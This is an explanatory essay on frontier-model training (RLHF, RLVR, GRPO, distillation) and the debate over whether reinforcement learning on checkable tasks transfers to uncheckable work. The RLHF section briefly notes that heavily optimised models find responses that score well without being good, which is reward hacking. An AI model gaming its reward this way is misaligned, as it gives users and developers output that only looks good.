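# What reinforcement learning, distillation and scaling can and cannot generalise to

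## How frontier models are trained and what it means to check an answer

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. Their developers now improve them mainly through more training compute, reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, and distillation, in which a student model imitates a stronger teacher. Progress in mathematics and programming has been fast, but researchers disagree about how far the abilities gained this way extend to work that no program can check, such as planning a research project or running a company. To follow this disagreement, readers need to know roughly how the training works and at what point answers are checked.

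### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining. The developer feeds the network a very large body of text, and at every position the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. An optimiser then adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, a model from December 2025, was pretrained on 27 trillion tokens, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training. The result of pretraining is a base model. It holds a great deal of information about language and the world, but it continues text and does not reliably answer requests. In Lambert's example, a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?"

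Post-training is everything developers do to a base model after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect instructions paired with good responses and continue next-token training on them, so that the model learns to imitate those responses. Human writers supplied the examples at first, but other language models increasingly do.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains models for qualities that people can recognise more easily than define. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. Developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which a person prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the reward model's scores for the two responses. Under this assumption, people prefer a response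 with a one-point lead about 73% of the time. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The method needs no reference answer, so it works for a letter of condolence as well as for a sum. However, the score only approximates what people want, and with enough optimisation the language model will find responses that score well without being good.

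Nathan Lambert and colleagues named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Tulu 3* (2024). They kept the objective of RLHF but replaced the reward model with a verifier, a program (or sometimes another model) that checks whether an attempt is correct. In mathematics the verifier typically compares the final answer with a known one, and in programming it runs the code against tests.

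This last stage has quickly become a larger part of training. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became standard around the launch of ChatGPT, did not have it. By Lambert's account, InstructGPT used about 10,000 example responses, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 added RLVR on roughly 10,000 prompts, after a million instruction examples and a million preference pairs. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model of 2025, made RLVR the central stage and ran it until the gains levelled off. Several 2026 recipes train specialist models with extensive reinforcement learning and then distil them into a single model. Scale AI, which supplies training data to Meta, Google DeepMind and others, told Kantrowitz (2026) in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that more than half of its training work now involved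 reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. This figure is self-reported and covers only one supplier, but it is consistent with the published recipes.

### What one step of reinforcement learning does

*DéjàQ* (2026) gives the RLVR objective in its common form. Averaged over the training tasks, it reads

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

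Here x is a task from the training set D, and y is one complete attempt at it, called a rollout, sampled from the model π with its current weights θ. The reward r is 1 if the verifier accepts the attempt and 0 otherwise. The second term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the one that training started from, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models have dropped this term, because a verifier is harder to exploit than a reward model and because the model can explore more when it is free to move further from the reference.

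Because the reward is either 0 or 1, its expected value is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. The objective doesn't depend on how the attempt reached its answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

To raise that probability the algorithm needs to know which attempts were better than expected. An older method, PPO, trains an additional network of about the same size as the model to predict the expected reward. Shao and colleagues did away with it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where they introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same question several times, and the group's own average serves as the expectation. The advantage of attempt i is

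$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The right attempts are 0.75 above the mean and the wrong ones 0.25 below it, so the variance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625)/8 = 0.1875 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each right attempt therefore gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. These figures come from dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of attempts, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Dividing by seven instead would give +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) lists the choice of divisor, group size and the diversity of rewards among the factors that affect the quality of the estimate.

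The update then raises the probability of every token in the two right attempts and lowers the probability of every token in the six wrong ones, in proportion to these numbers. A cap limits how much any one update can reward a change in probability. All tokens in an attempt share one advantage, so the update also reinforces any false step in a successful attempt. *DeepSeekMath* also tests a version that scores each reasoning step, which requires another model to judge the steps.

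A correct attempt gets a larger advantage when fewer attempts are correct. If only one of the eight had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65. If none had been right, every reward would equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a critical failure mode of RLVR. The model also learns nothing when all eight are right. This kind of reinforcement learning therefore works on tasks that the model can already do some of the time. Lambert reports that many developers select such problems by sampling, say, 16 attempts at each one beforehand and keeping only those that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

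### What makes a task checkable

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turned the dependence on checks into a general prediction. Many tasks are far easier to verify than to solve, a sudoku being the plainest case. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He names five properties that make a task verifiable in this sense:

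1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Scale: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions to the same problem, and not merely pass or fail them.

Most of these matter in GRPO because a slow check, or one that handles a single attempt at a time, means fewer updates, and a noisy check gives some attempts advantages of the wrong sign. Preparation can also make a task easier to check. With an answer key, a competition problem can be checked by comparing strings, and a good set of test cases makes it possible to check code without reading it.

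As evidence for the law, Wei points out that AI systems have solved most of the benchmarks proposed so far, and that nearly all popular benchmarks have the first four properties. The second point weakens the first, because if researchers only build benchmarks for checkable tasks, we cannot infer from solved benchmarks how AI systems do on other tasks. The law is also about training on a task directly. His main example, Google's AlphaEvolve, searches for better solutions to one problem at a time (such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons), and he notes that it need not generalise to anything else.

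In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that a system can practise a task if the environment is resettable, efficient and rewardable, which means that the system can start over, make many attempts and have each one scored automatically. The environment here is the task together with its tools, its simulated world and its check. If these conditions aren't met, he writes, the ability has to come from imitation or from generalisation, "fingers crossed".

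Real tasks can be put in a rough order by these standards, starting with problems that have numerical answers, since comparing two numbers takes almost no effort. Code with unit tests comes close behind, although the tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) grants that even many machine-written tests verify larger systems only "to an extent". Formal proofs come third because somebody first has to put the mathematics into a language such as Lean. The check is then more complete than either of the others, because the checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. This leaves open only whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

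A competent reader has to check the kind of written proof that mathematicians publish, and readers miss gaps. Software design is harder to check. Tests can show that a program runs today, but it takes two years to find out whether its structure will still be easy to change by then. A research plan has no answer key, its results arrive after months, and a sensible plan can fail through bad luck. Running a business is the hardest to check, even though anyone can read the profit off the accounts. Profit takes years to come in and depends on much besides the decisions being graded, and nobody can restart the same company from the same point to try something else.

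*LLM verification* (2025) partly departs from this order. It argues that verification takes fewer resources when human judgement is the ground truth than when the ground truth lies in the world. For example, a language model can learn to predict whether readers will find a paragraph clear, but it cannot determine by reading whether a drug works.

### Different ways of being hard to verify

A task is partially verifiable if a verifier can check its result only in some respects, or only noisily, slowly or at high cost. People often call all such tasks "hard to verify", which hides differences that matter for training.

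Some checks are hard only because they are expensive. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, to use one of Wei's examples, but a developer with enough money can hire fact-checkers. Other checks are slow. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits a population takes years. Money helps less with these checks, but they do eventually give a result. A forecast or strategy memo that nobody can grade on the day it is written may be gradable six months later.

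For some tasks, people disagree about which answer is correct. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel collected cases from the history of astronomy in *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*. When Copernicus published his sun-centred system in 1543, it was no simpler than Ptolemy's and predicted the positions of the planets less accurately. It did predict the phases of Venus, which Galileo observed in 1610, but so did Tycho Brahe's rival scheme, in which the sun circles the earth and the other planets circle the sun. Nobody measured the small yearly shift of the stars, which would have been evidence against Brahe's scheme, until 1838. A verifier that scored theories on accuracy in 1543 would have rewarded Ptolemy's system, which was wrong.

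Patel's other pair of cases is perhaps more troubling for outcome rewards. Uranus strayed from its predicted path, so Le Verrier inferred an unseen planet, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where he said it would be. Mercury also strayed, by 43 arcseconds a century, and astronomers inferred another planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. General relativity later explained the discrepancy. The reasoning was much the same in both cases, but an outcome reward would have reinforced it in the first and penalised it in the second. Patel concludes that scientists must have relied on judgement that nobody has managed to articulate, much less build into a training loop.

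A task can also be hard to check because its goal is unclear. *Benchmarking Real Work* calls a task "fuzzy" to the degree that it is hard to evaluate. It separates tasks whose goal nobody has settled from tasks whose goal is clear but where it is hard to tell whether the work has met it. Better instruments help only with the second kind.

A task can have a reliable check and still be hard to train on. It is easy to check whether an AI agent ordered the right item from an online shop, but a thousand copies of the agent cannot practise the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon will detect and block them. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel calls the missing property "grindability", which means that developers can run many attempts in parallel against a simulator that behaves the same way each time. Developers can build copies of popular websites for this,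 but doing so takes considerable labour.

How checkable a task looks depends on who is attempting it. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving one research-reproduction task to 12 models released over three years. The earliest models' attempts were so far from correct that a check would have had almost nothing to grade, so the task would have looked unverifiable at the time. Some tasks that look unverifiable now may also become checkable as models improve. This may not be true of all of them, because some checks depend on physical processes that better attempts can't speed up, such as waiting for the Earth to move along its orbit to measure a star's parallax.

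### Four meanings of "generalise"

Whether reinforcement learning "generalises" has at least four senses, and evidence for one is often offered as evidence for another.

Generalisation can mean that what a model learns in training also improves its answers to harder problems of the same kind, checked in the same way. This matters in practice under GRPO because problems that the model never solves contribute nothing to its training, so its first progress on them has to come from training on easier ones.

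Generalising can mean carrying over to longer tasks. A common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which a model succeeds half the time. For software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts a horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026, but one closer to hours or days at 90% reliability. A model could therefore succeed at much longer tasks without making any progress on work that can't be checked.

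The remaining two senses are transfer to other subjects, as when training on mathematics improves programming, and transfer from checkable to uncheckable work. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) show how much the two can differ. They trained a small, 4-billion-parameter base model on 5,000 competition mathematics problems with a verifier. Its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, rose from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the training set contained almost no programming. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers to open-ended requests with those of a reference model, its win rate rose from 4.3% to 29.9%. The same base model trained on chat prompts with a reward model reached 61.2%, and did nearly as well on programming as the mathematics-trained model. The mathematics training therefore transferred almost fully to another checkable subject and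 about halfway to open-ended conversation.

The comparison has limits. A language model judged the answers on AlpacaEval 2, and the rewards for the chat training came from a model fitted to human preferences, so the second method had the advantage of training on something similar to the test. Agreeable answers to everyday requests are also very different from a sound research plan.

### The claim in dispute

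Patel says the leading companies are betting that training AI systems on millions of verifiable tasks in thousands of environments will produce general problem-solving skill, including the ability to work for weeks on an open-ended task despite errors and ambiguity. People can doubt this and still accept that some transfer occurs. Chetan Rane of Scale AI told Kantrowitz that there is proof of some generalisation, but also "fundamental limitations". Wing VC's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify* reports that even Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has reservations. It quotes him as 90% sure of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, with his deepest remaining uncertainty about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR or writing a novel.

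The disputed claim is that more compute, RLVR and distillation produce large gains on tasks that a system can practise with an easy and reliable check, and much smaller gains on partially verifiable tasks, with mathematics as the main exception. The claim is about improvement rather than current ability. According to *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, there is some consensus that current models are worse at hard-to-verify work, and the open question is whether they are getting better at it over time.

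Mathematics counts as the exception because the standard training reward depends only on a final answer, while mathematical research consists largely of written proofs, which have no final answer to compare and which a reader has to judge. A model that learned from answer keys and can write a correct and original proof has therefore acquired an ability that its reward never measured. However, a formal checker can in principle check any proof, and repeating an attempt takes only compute and no contact with the outside world. Success in mathematics may therefore show that abilities transfer from checkable to uncheckable work, or only that proofs were checkable all along.

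## The view that broad reinforcement learning will generalise

Dario Amodei defended the companies' bet in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He thinks reinforcement learning is now at a stage that pretraining passed years ago. Early language models learned from a narrow range of text and were poor at predicting anything else. Models began to generalise once developers trained them on a broad range of text, and Amodei expects the same to happen with reinforcement learning as developers add more kinds of task.

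### The Big Blob of Compute

Amodei's argument starts from "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a document he dates to 2017. Its thesis is that clever new methods matter little and a few basic ingredients determine how capable a system becomes. Amodei recalls listing seven: raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that still works at very large scale, and two related to keeping the calculations numerically stable.

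The document wasn't specifically about language models, and its approach covers training a model to predict text or to reach a goal. Amodei treats the objective rewards of mathematics and code and the more subjective rewards of RLHF as versions of the same thing. So on his account, models can also be trained this way on work that no program can check, though the reward is presumably less reliable.

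He told Patel that the recipe now works for reinforcement learning as it did for pretraining. Other companies have published results in which a model's score on contest mathematics rises with the logarithm of training time, and he said Anthropic sees the same on a wide variety of tasks. He offered no data for Anthropic's results, and Patel remarked that no scaling law for reinforcement learning is publicly known. The claim is also about tasks that the models train on. Even if performance on all of them improves smoothly with more training, developers don't yet know whether that training improves anything else.

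### From GPT-1 to GPT-2

Amodei bases that further step on what he saw at OpenAI. He remembers that GPT-1 was trained on about a billion words of literary text, mostly fan fiction, and that getting better at predicting the fiction didn't make it much better at predicting other kinds of writing. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, which covered far more subjects and styles, and the model began to generalise. Amodei recalls giving a model a list of houses with their sizes and prices. The model continued the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression, although that exact exercise wasn't in its training data.

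Amodei sees reinforcement learning following the same path. Developers began with mathematics competitions, moved on to code, and are now adding many other tasks. On this view, weak transfer from training on mathematics alone shows little about what broad training will do. Yin and colleagues found partial transfer to conversation, but Amodei could reply that their small model is the GPT-1 of reinforcement learning. That reply is fair, but it means outside researchers, who can rarely afford anything larger, will struggle to test his view.

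GPT-2 was a much larger model than GPT-1 and learned from much more text. Several of Amodei's seven ingredients therefore changed at once, and the comparison can't isolate the effect of breadth. I think what "broad" means in the two cases is a more serious problem for the analogy.

A web scrape contains nearly every kind of writing a language model might be tested on, whereas a collection of environments contains only tasks for which someone could write an automated check. Adding a thousand more environments widens the range of checkable tasks, but the dispute is over whether the training transfers to tasks outside that range. The house-price example gives Amodei some support, since the model had not practised that exercise, although the web is full of similar tables. Developers also mix in subjective rewards, so their training isn't confined to checkable tasks.

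### Why build environments for Slack and Excel?

Patel objected that a system that learned as people do would not need purpose-built environments to learn Excel, PowerPoint or a web browser. Some companies now seem to exist to teach models how to use Slack or a particular programming interface, an effort that is hard to explain if models that learn such things on the fly are here or nearly here. Patel loosely attributed this objection to Richard Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher whose essay "The Bitter Lesson" Amodei had cited as making basically the same point as his own document.

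Amodei replied, speaking only for Anthropic, that the company wants its environments to be varied enough for a model to cope with tasks it has never seen, and doesn't aim to teach every skill. Similarly, in pretraining, developers collect enough varied text for a model to cope with text it has never seen, without trying to show it every combination of words.

This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't show that the environments have the effect he wants. The spending is weak evidence for either side, because an Excel environment may be the only way to make a model good at Excel if transfer is poor, and it still adds variety if transfer is strong. A company also has reason to train its models on the programs its customers use most, even when transfer is strong.

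### Learning within a session

The objection about Excel is part of a larger one about sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gains from each example. Models pretrain on trillions of tokens, far more than the number of words a person hears or reads in a lifetime. Amodei accepts that this is a puzzle but guesses that it doesn't matter. A network starts from random weights, whereas evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain, so he places training somewhere between human evolution and human learning.

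Patel summarises the economic half of the optimists' argument more clearly in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He estimates that models are about a millionth as sample-efficient as humans during training. But a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of user sessions, so on this view what matters is how quickly the model learns within a session. This is in-context learning, in which a model adapts to the information it is given while its weights stay fixed.

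Employers often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful. On the optimists' account, a model might skip this period if six months of material fitted into its context window, the text it can take in at once. Amodei says that a million tokens can amount to days of human learning. As a rough check, a person reading 250 words a minute needs about 67 hours to read a million words, or just over eight working days. At that rate, six months of full-time reading would cover about 15 million words. Amodei regards lengthening the window as an engineering problem of training models at the greater length and finding the memory to serve them.

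Amodei's main example is programming. An engineer may need months to learn a large codebase, while a model can read it into its context and start work. Patel answered that a codebase is an unusually complete written record, and that few other jobs have one. Patel's video editors learn his tastes and his audience's over many months. Language models are perhaps a seven out of ten at picking clips from a transcript, and he can't coach them as he would an employee. Amodei thinks a sufficiently capable model could study the past interviews, the past edits and the audience's reactions, and then ask questions. This would work if the relevant knowledge is recorded or people can put it into words when asked.

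Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in an April 2026 podcast interview that the reason to train models with reinforcement learning at all is to help them learn in context more efficiently (The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*). If so, practice in one environment could help in another even when the two share no subject matter, because the model has practised working out how to handle something unfamiliar.

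Amodei's own claim is fairly cautious. He thinks broad training and in-context learning together "may just be enough", but he calls in-context learning a somewhat weaker and shorter-term version of learning on the job. He says Anthropic is also working on models that keep learning after release.

### Where Amodei places his doubt

Amodei uses "country of geniuses in a data center" to mean AI systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can use the same computer interfaces as people. He gives a 10% chance that we won't have them within ten years. He attributes roughly half of that to outside shocks, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories, and the other half to tasks that nobody can verify. He expects AI to succeed at end-to-end programming in one or two years. He describes his well-known faster forecast, that the whole "country" will arrive in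 one to three years, as closer to a 50/50 hunch.

Patel suggested that anyone who singles out verifiable tasks must doubt that the models generalise. Amodei disagreed, saying that generalisation was why he was almost sure. "We already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't," he said, without giving an example. He said he could be wrong if models did all the verifiable work and many of these abilities generalised, but did not cover everything else. The sceptics expect something close to this, and Amodei differs from them mainly in giving it about one chance in twenty.

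### Similar claims from OpenAI and Google

Pachocki proposes a mechanism for this generalisation, which Amodei does not. Asked in an interview whether medicine, law and finance would see gains like those in mathematics and code, he said he expected so, because tasks that are hard to evaluate have much in common with long ones. A mathematical problem may have a clear criterion of success, but if it takes a year to solve, it is unclear what to do on the first day. To do such work, a model has to learn to judge partial progress, and the same skill would help with tasks that have no clear test of success.

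The reasoning is plausible, but proofs give more reliable feedback than legal work. If a model misjudges its progress on a long proof, the proof eventually fails and training can correct the mistake, whereas a poor legal strategy can still win. Practice on long checkable tasks may therefore help most with other long tasks whose results reliably show how good the work was. According to The Transcript Desk, Pachocki also said in the interview that OpenAI had seen encouraging signs in scaling reinforcement learning in more general domains. He gave no figures, and gains from training directly in those domains would not be evidence of transfer from mathematics.

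In June 2025, in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, OpenAI's Noam Brown called Deep Research, the company's tool for writing research reports, an "existence proof" that models can succeed without easily verifiable rewards. The tool's popularity suggests that people find its reports useful, but it doesn't show where the ability came from, since a developer can also train a model on reports that people or other models have graded. Brown sees slow feedback as the best argument for long timelines. If a model thinks for three weeks, each test of it takes at least three weeks, and evaluating a drug that might extend human life takes far longer.

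Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said in Sequoia Capital's *Google’s Jeff Dean on the Coming Era of Virtual Engineers* that there is a reasonably clear path to more capable computer-using agents through more reinforcement learning and more experience for the agents to learn from. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, spoke more directly about transfer in May 2026. According to the episode notes for Unsupervised Learning's *Gemini Co-Lead on World Models, RL's Next Domains & Continual Learning*, he thinks training on narrow domains like mathematics and code "generalizes surprisingly well".

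Some published research points the same way. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) cites DeepSeek-R1, which writes unusually good fiction and other creative prose although most of its reinforcement learning was on reasoning tasks. The rest may have included some training on writing, so this is suggestive at best. The same paper cites work by Huan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning on mathematics carried over to a wide range of general tasks, while supervised fine-tuning did so only to a limited extent.

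### Anthropic's "same curve"

Anthropic has published more numbers than the others. Its June 2026 paper *When AI builds itself* describes a future in which progress stalls as unlikely, because every capability the company can measure "has so far followed the same curve", including "squishier" ones like code quality and success on open-ended tasks. This claim leaves out whatever Anthropic cannot measure, and the evidence comes largely from its own software and research work.

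Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, reaching 76% in May 2026. A session counts as a success if another copy of Claude judges that the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. Open-ended tasks have no clear specification, but their results can still be checkable. In Anthropic's example, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the debugging flag responsible. It was easy to check whether the crashes stopped, even though the solution couldn't have been specified in advance. The evidence on code quality is weaker. Many employees, though not all, think that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good.

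Anthropic's test of research judgement comes closer to the disputed kind of work. The company picked 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

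Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had done badly, so these percentages don't mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because the models faced the same situations, although a Claude judge may favour the way newer Claude models write.

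One fully checkable test measures how much Claude can speed up the code that trains a small model. Over roughly the past year, Claude's score rose from about 3 times the starting speed to about 52 times. All these measures are improving, but a speed multiple, a success rate and staff opinions have no common scale, so they can't show that judgement is improving as fast as optimisation. Anthropic calls it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods could produce the judgement needed to choose which problems to work on.

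### What the view predicts

If Amodei is right, adding new kinds of environment should improve models at kinds of work that developers left out of training, and the effect should grow as the range of environments widens. A laboratory could test this by keeping one kind of work, such as legal work, out of its reinforcement learning and measuring the model's ability at it each time the laboratory added other tasks. None of the figures that Amodei, Pachocki and Anthropic cite in these statements comes from such a test. The log-linear curves describe tasks that the models practised. Anthropic's internal scores do cover less structured work, but they can't show whether the results come from transfer or from direct training on similar work.

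The forecasts also differ in how well they test this view. Amodei expects models to handle programming from end to end by about early 2028, but many sceptics also expect rapid progress there, because so much of programming can be checked. Pachocki's forecast for medicine, law and finance is a better test, if developers disclose how much they trained on each field.

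## The view that progress stays close to what can be checked and repeated

Most sceptics accept that reinforcement learning works well on tasks a model can practise, but they give different reasons why the gains might stop there. Some think abilities hardly transfer to other kinds of work. Others think abilities do transfer, but that models will level off at a lower standard on work nobody can check. Another worry is that certain jobs can only be learned by doing them, so a model whose weights stop changing at release can't learn them. These views are independent, and different observations would count against each.

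### Why computer use has been slow

At the start of his June 2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel judges that AI has improved much more slowly at computer use than at mathematics and code, even though it is easy to check whether an agent has submitted a tax return. This is hard to explain if a reliable check is all that training needs.

His explanation is a lack of grindability. Models learn so little from each attempt that practice has to be easy to repeat. A developer can take a repository with a missing feature, make a thousand identical copies and set an agent to work on each, whereas copying a website is laborious.

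Patel mentions two other possible causes: pretraining data includes far less good visual data than text, and video fills the context window faster. If agents fail mainly because they misread the screen, slow progress on computer use is weak evidence for grindability. Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by giving a model the same task through a text interface. If the model orders the right item there but not in a browser, it has a problem with perception.

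Patel expects computer use to improve quickly once models can program well enough to build faithful copies of websites. If it improves just as fast without such copies, grindability matters less than he thinks. If he is right, fast progress on computer use would give Amodei's view little support, because developers wouldn't need the copies if programming skill transferred well to using a browser.

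### Work that nobody can restart

Patel asks how anyone would train a model to build a business, win court cases or help a candidate win an election. Developers can't copy a market or an electorate the way they can copy a website, and nobody can rerun such an attempt thousands of times with small changes to find out which decision mattered.

GRPO scores each attempt against the average of its group, so a model that tried running a company only once would learn nothing, whether the company thrived or went bankrupt. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that an AI learning by trial and error would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés before it learned to run one profitably.

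The best reply is that other methods can learn from a single long attempt. In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton described one that uses a value function, a learned estimate of how things will turn out from the current position. When a chess program captures a piece, its estimated chance of winning rises, and that rise immediately reinforces the move. Similarly, the founder of a start-up can learn from signs of progress years before selling the company.

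This removes the wait for the final result, but the estimates still need a source. A chess program can play millions of games to find out what a captured piece is worth, but nobody has millions of start-ups to learn from. A model might get passable estimates from reading about other people's companies. A model running a real business well after practising only on tasks inside a data centre would be strong evidence against Patel's argument.

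### What Amodei's remark on context length supports

Patel also sees a hint of weak transfer in Amodei's explanation of why models often do worse when their context is very long. Amodei told him that a developer may train a model at one context length and serve it at a longer one, and then "maybe you get these degradations". Patel infers that reinforcement learning on short tasks doesn't necessarily make a model good at long ones. If so, it is hard to see how practising office tasks would teach a model to build a business as well as Sam Walton, the founder of Walmart. Patel adds that he may be reading too much into the remark.

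Amodei's remark is probably about context length, so it supports only the narrower point that models may not cope with longer inputs than they had in training. A model can fail at an unfamiliar context length even when the task is as simple as finding a name in a document. Long projects are different because they involve planning and recovering from mistakes.

Amodei's remedy is to train models at the greater length. Patel could reply that this gives them more of the practice they lacked, and that developers can't provide such practice for building a company.

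Anthropic reports that METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. We would need to know how long its training tasks were to count this as transfer from short tasks to long ones.

### The claim that transfer is weak

In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made the broader claim that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was trying to explain why they do so well on hard tests and then fail in ordinary use. In his example, a user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model introduces a second one. When the user asks it to fix the second bug, it brings back the first.

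Sutskever suspects that developers choose training environments with the tests they will report at release in mind. If the models also generalise poorly, their scores will overstate how useful they are. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other does well after 100 hours. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first.

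He doesn't think evolution fully explains why people learn so much better. It may have prepared us for seeing and moving, but people also learn mathematics and code efficiently, and our ancestors had no use for either. He takes this as a sign that people have a better way of learning, and says he has ideas about it that he can't discuss.

Sutskever's comparison is persuasive about efficiency, but the companies don't need a model to learn as much per hour as a gifted student. They can give it the equivalent of 10,000 hours in each of thousands of subjects, and his argument doesn't rule out that a little transfer from each might add up to a lot.

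Sutton's more fundamental objection is that predicting text doesn't give a model a goal or any way to find out that it was wrong. "Large language models are about mimicking people," he told Patel. Patel pointed out that reinforcement learning does give models a goal, such as solving olympiad problems. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because it consists of working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas a system has to learn from experience what happens in the physical world.

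"We're not seeing transfer anywhere," he said. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, finds a solution to the problems it is given, but in his view nothing in it favours solutions that also work on other problems. He thinks that when a network does generalise well, it is because researchers kept adjusting it until it did. He doesn't count success on a set of problems that only one approach can solve as evidence of generalisation, because there was no worse solution for training to find.

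Patel offered programming as a counterexample, because there are many ways to meet a specification and models increasingly choose designs that developers like. Sutton again credited the researchers' adjustments. He may be right, but whether the credit belongs to the algorithm or the researchers matters little to someone who wants to know what the next model can do. The claim that there is no transfer, taken literally, is also hard to reconcile with the experiment by Yin and colleagues, in which training a small model on mathematics substantially improved its programming.

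Andrej Karpathy's account of uneven ability is easier to test. In *Verifiability*, from November 2025, he argues that the best predictor of which jobs computers would take over in the 1980s was whether the work could be specified exactly, as with typing or bookkeeping. For AI, he argues, the best predictor is whether the result can be verified. He therefore expects AI to progress quickly in mathematics and code, and more slowly in creative work, strategic work and tasks that depend on common sense.

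Karpathy's examples fit this account less well than they seem to. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, repeats one from a 2026 talk, in which models that excel at code advise walking to a car wash 50 metres away, even though the car has to be there to be washed. A program could easily check the answer to this question, so a lack of verifiability can't explain the mistake. A summary of the talk on MarketNews adds a second factor, how much attention laboratories gave a task in training. That would explain the car wash mistake, but it also makes the account harder to refute, because a task on which models lag may be either uncheckable or neglected.

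The car wash example is better evidence for weak transfer. If practice on code produced general good sense, a model trained on code could handle errands without being trained on them. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports another of Karpathy's contrasts, between ChatGPT's free voice mode, which fumbles simple questions, and OpenAI's paid programming agent, which can restructure a codebase in an hour. These are different models, and Karpathy thinks OpenAI has neglected the voice mode, so the contrast can't show how well either one generalises.

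If models improved almost as fast at work that developers left out of training as at work included in it, that would support Amodei, and Sutskever and Sutton would be wrong about this kind of training.

### The claim that progress levels off lower

Ord's June 2026 objection allows for more transfer. Anthropic had written that everything it could measure was following the same curve. Ord argued that tasks without a reliable check follow a different curve, with a lower plateau.

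He explained his reasoning to 80,000 Hours in July. Most skills lack the loop of attempts and checks that made models so good at mathematics and code, and he sees little theory of how a system would become superhuman at those skills. A model can still learn them by imitating people, but if it can only imitate, it would presumably plateau near the level of the best people it imitates, which would still be very useful.

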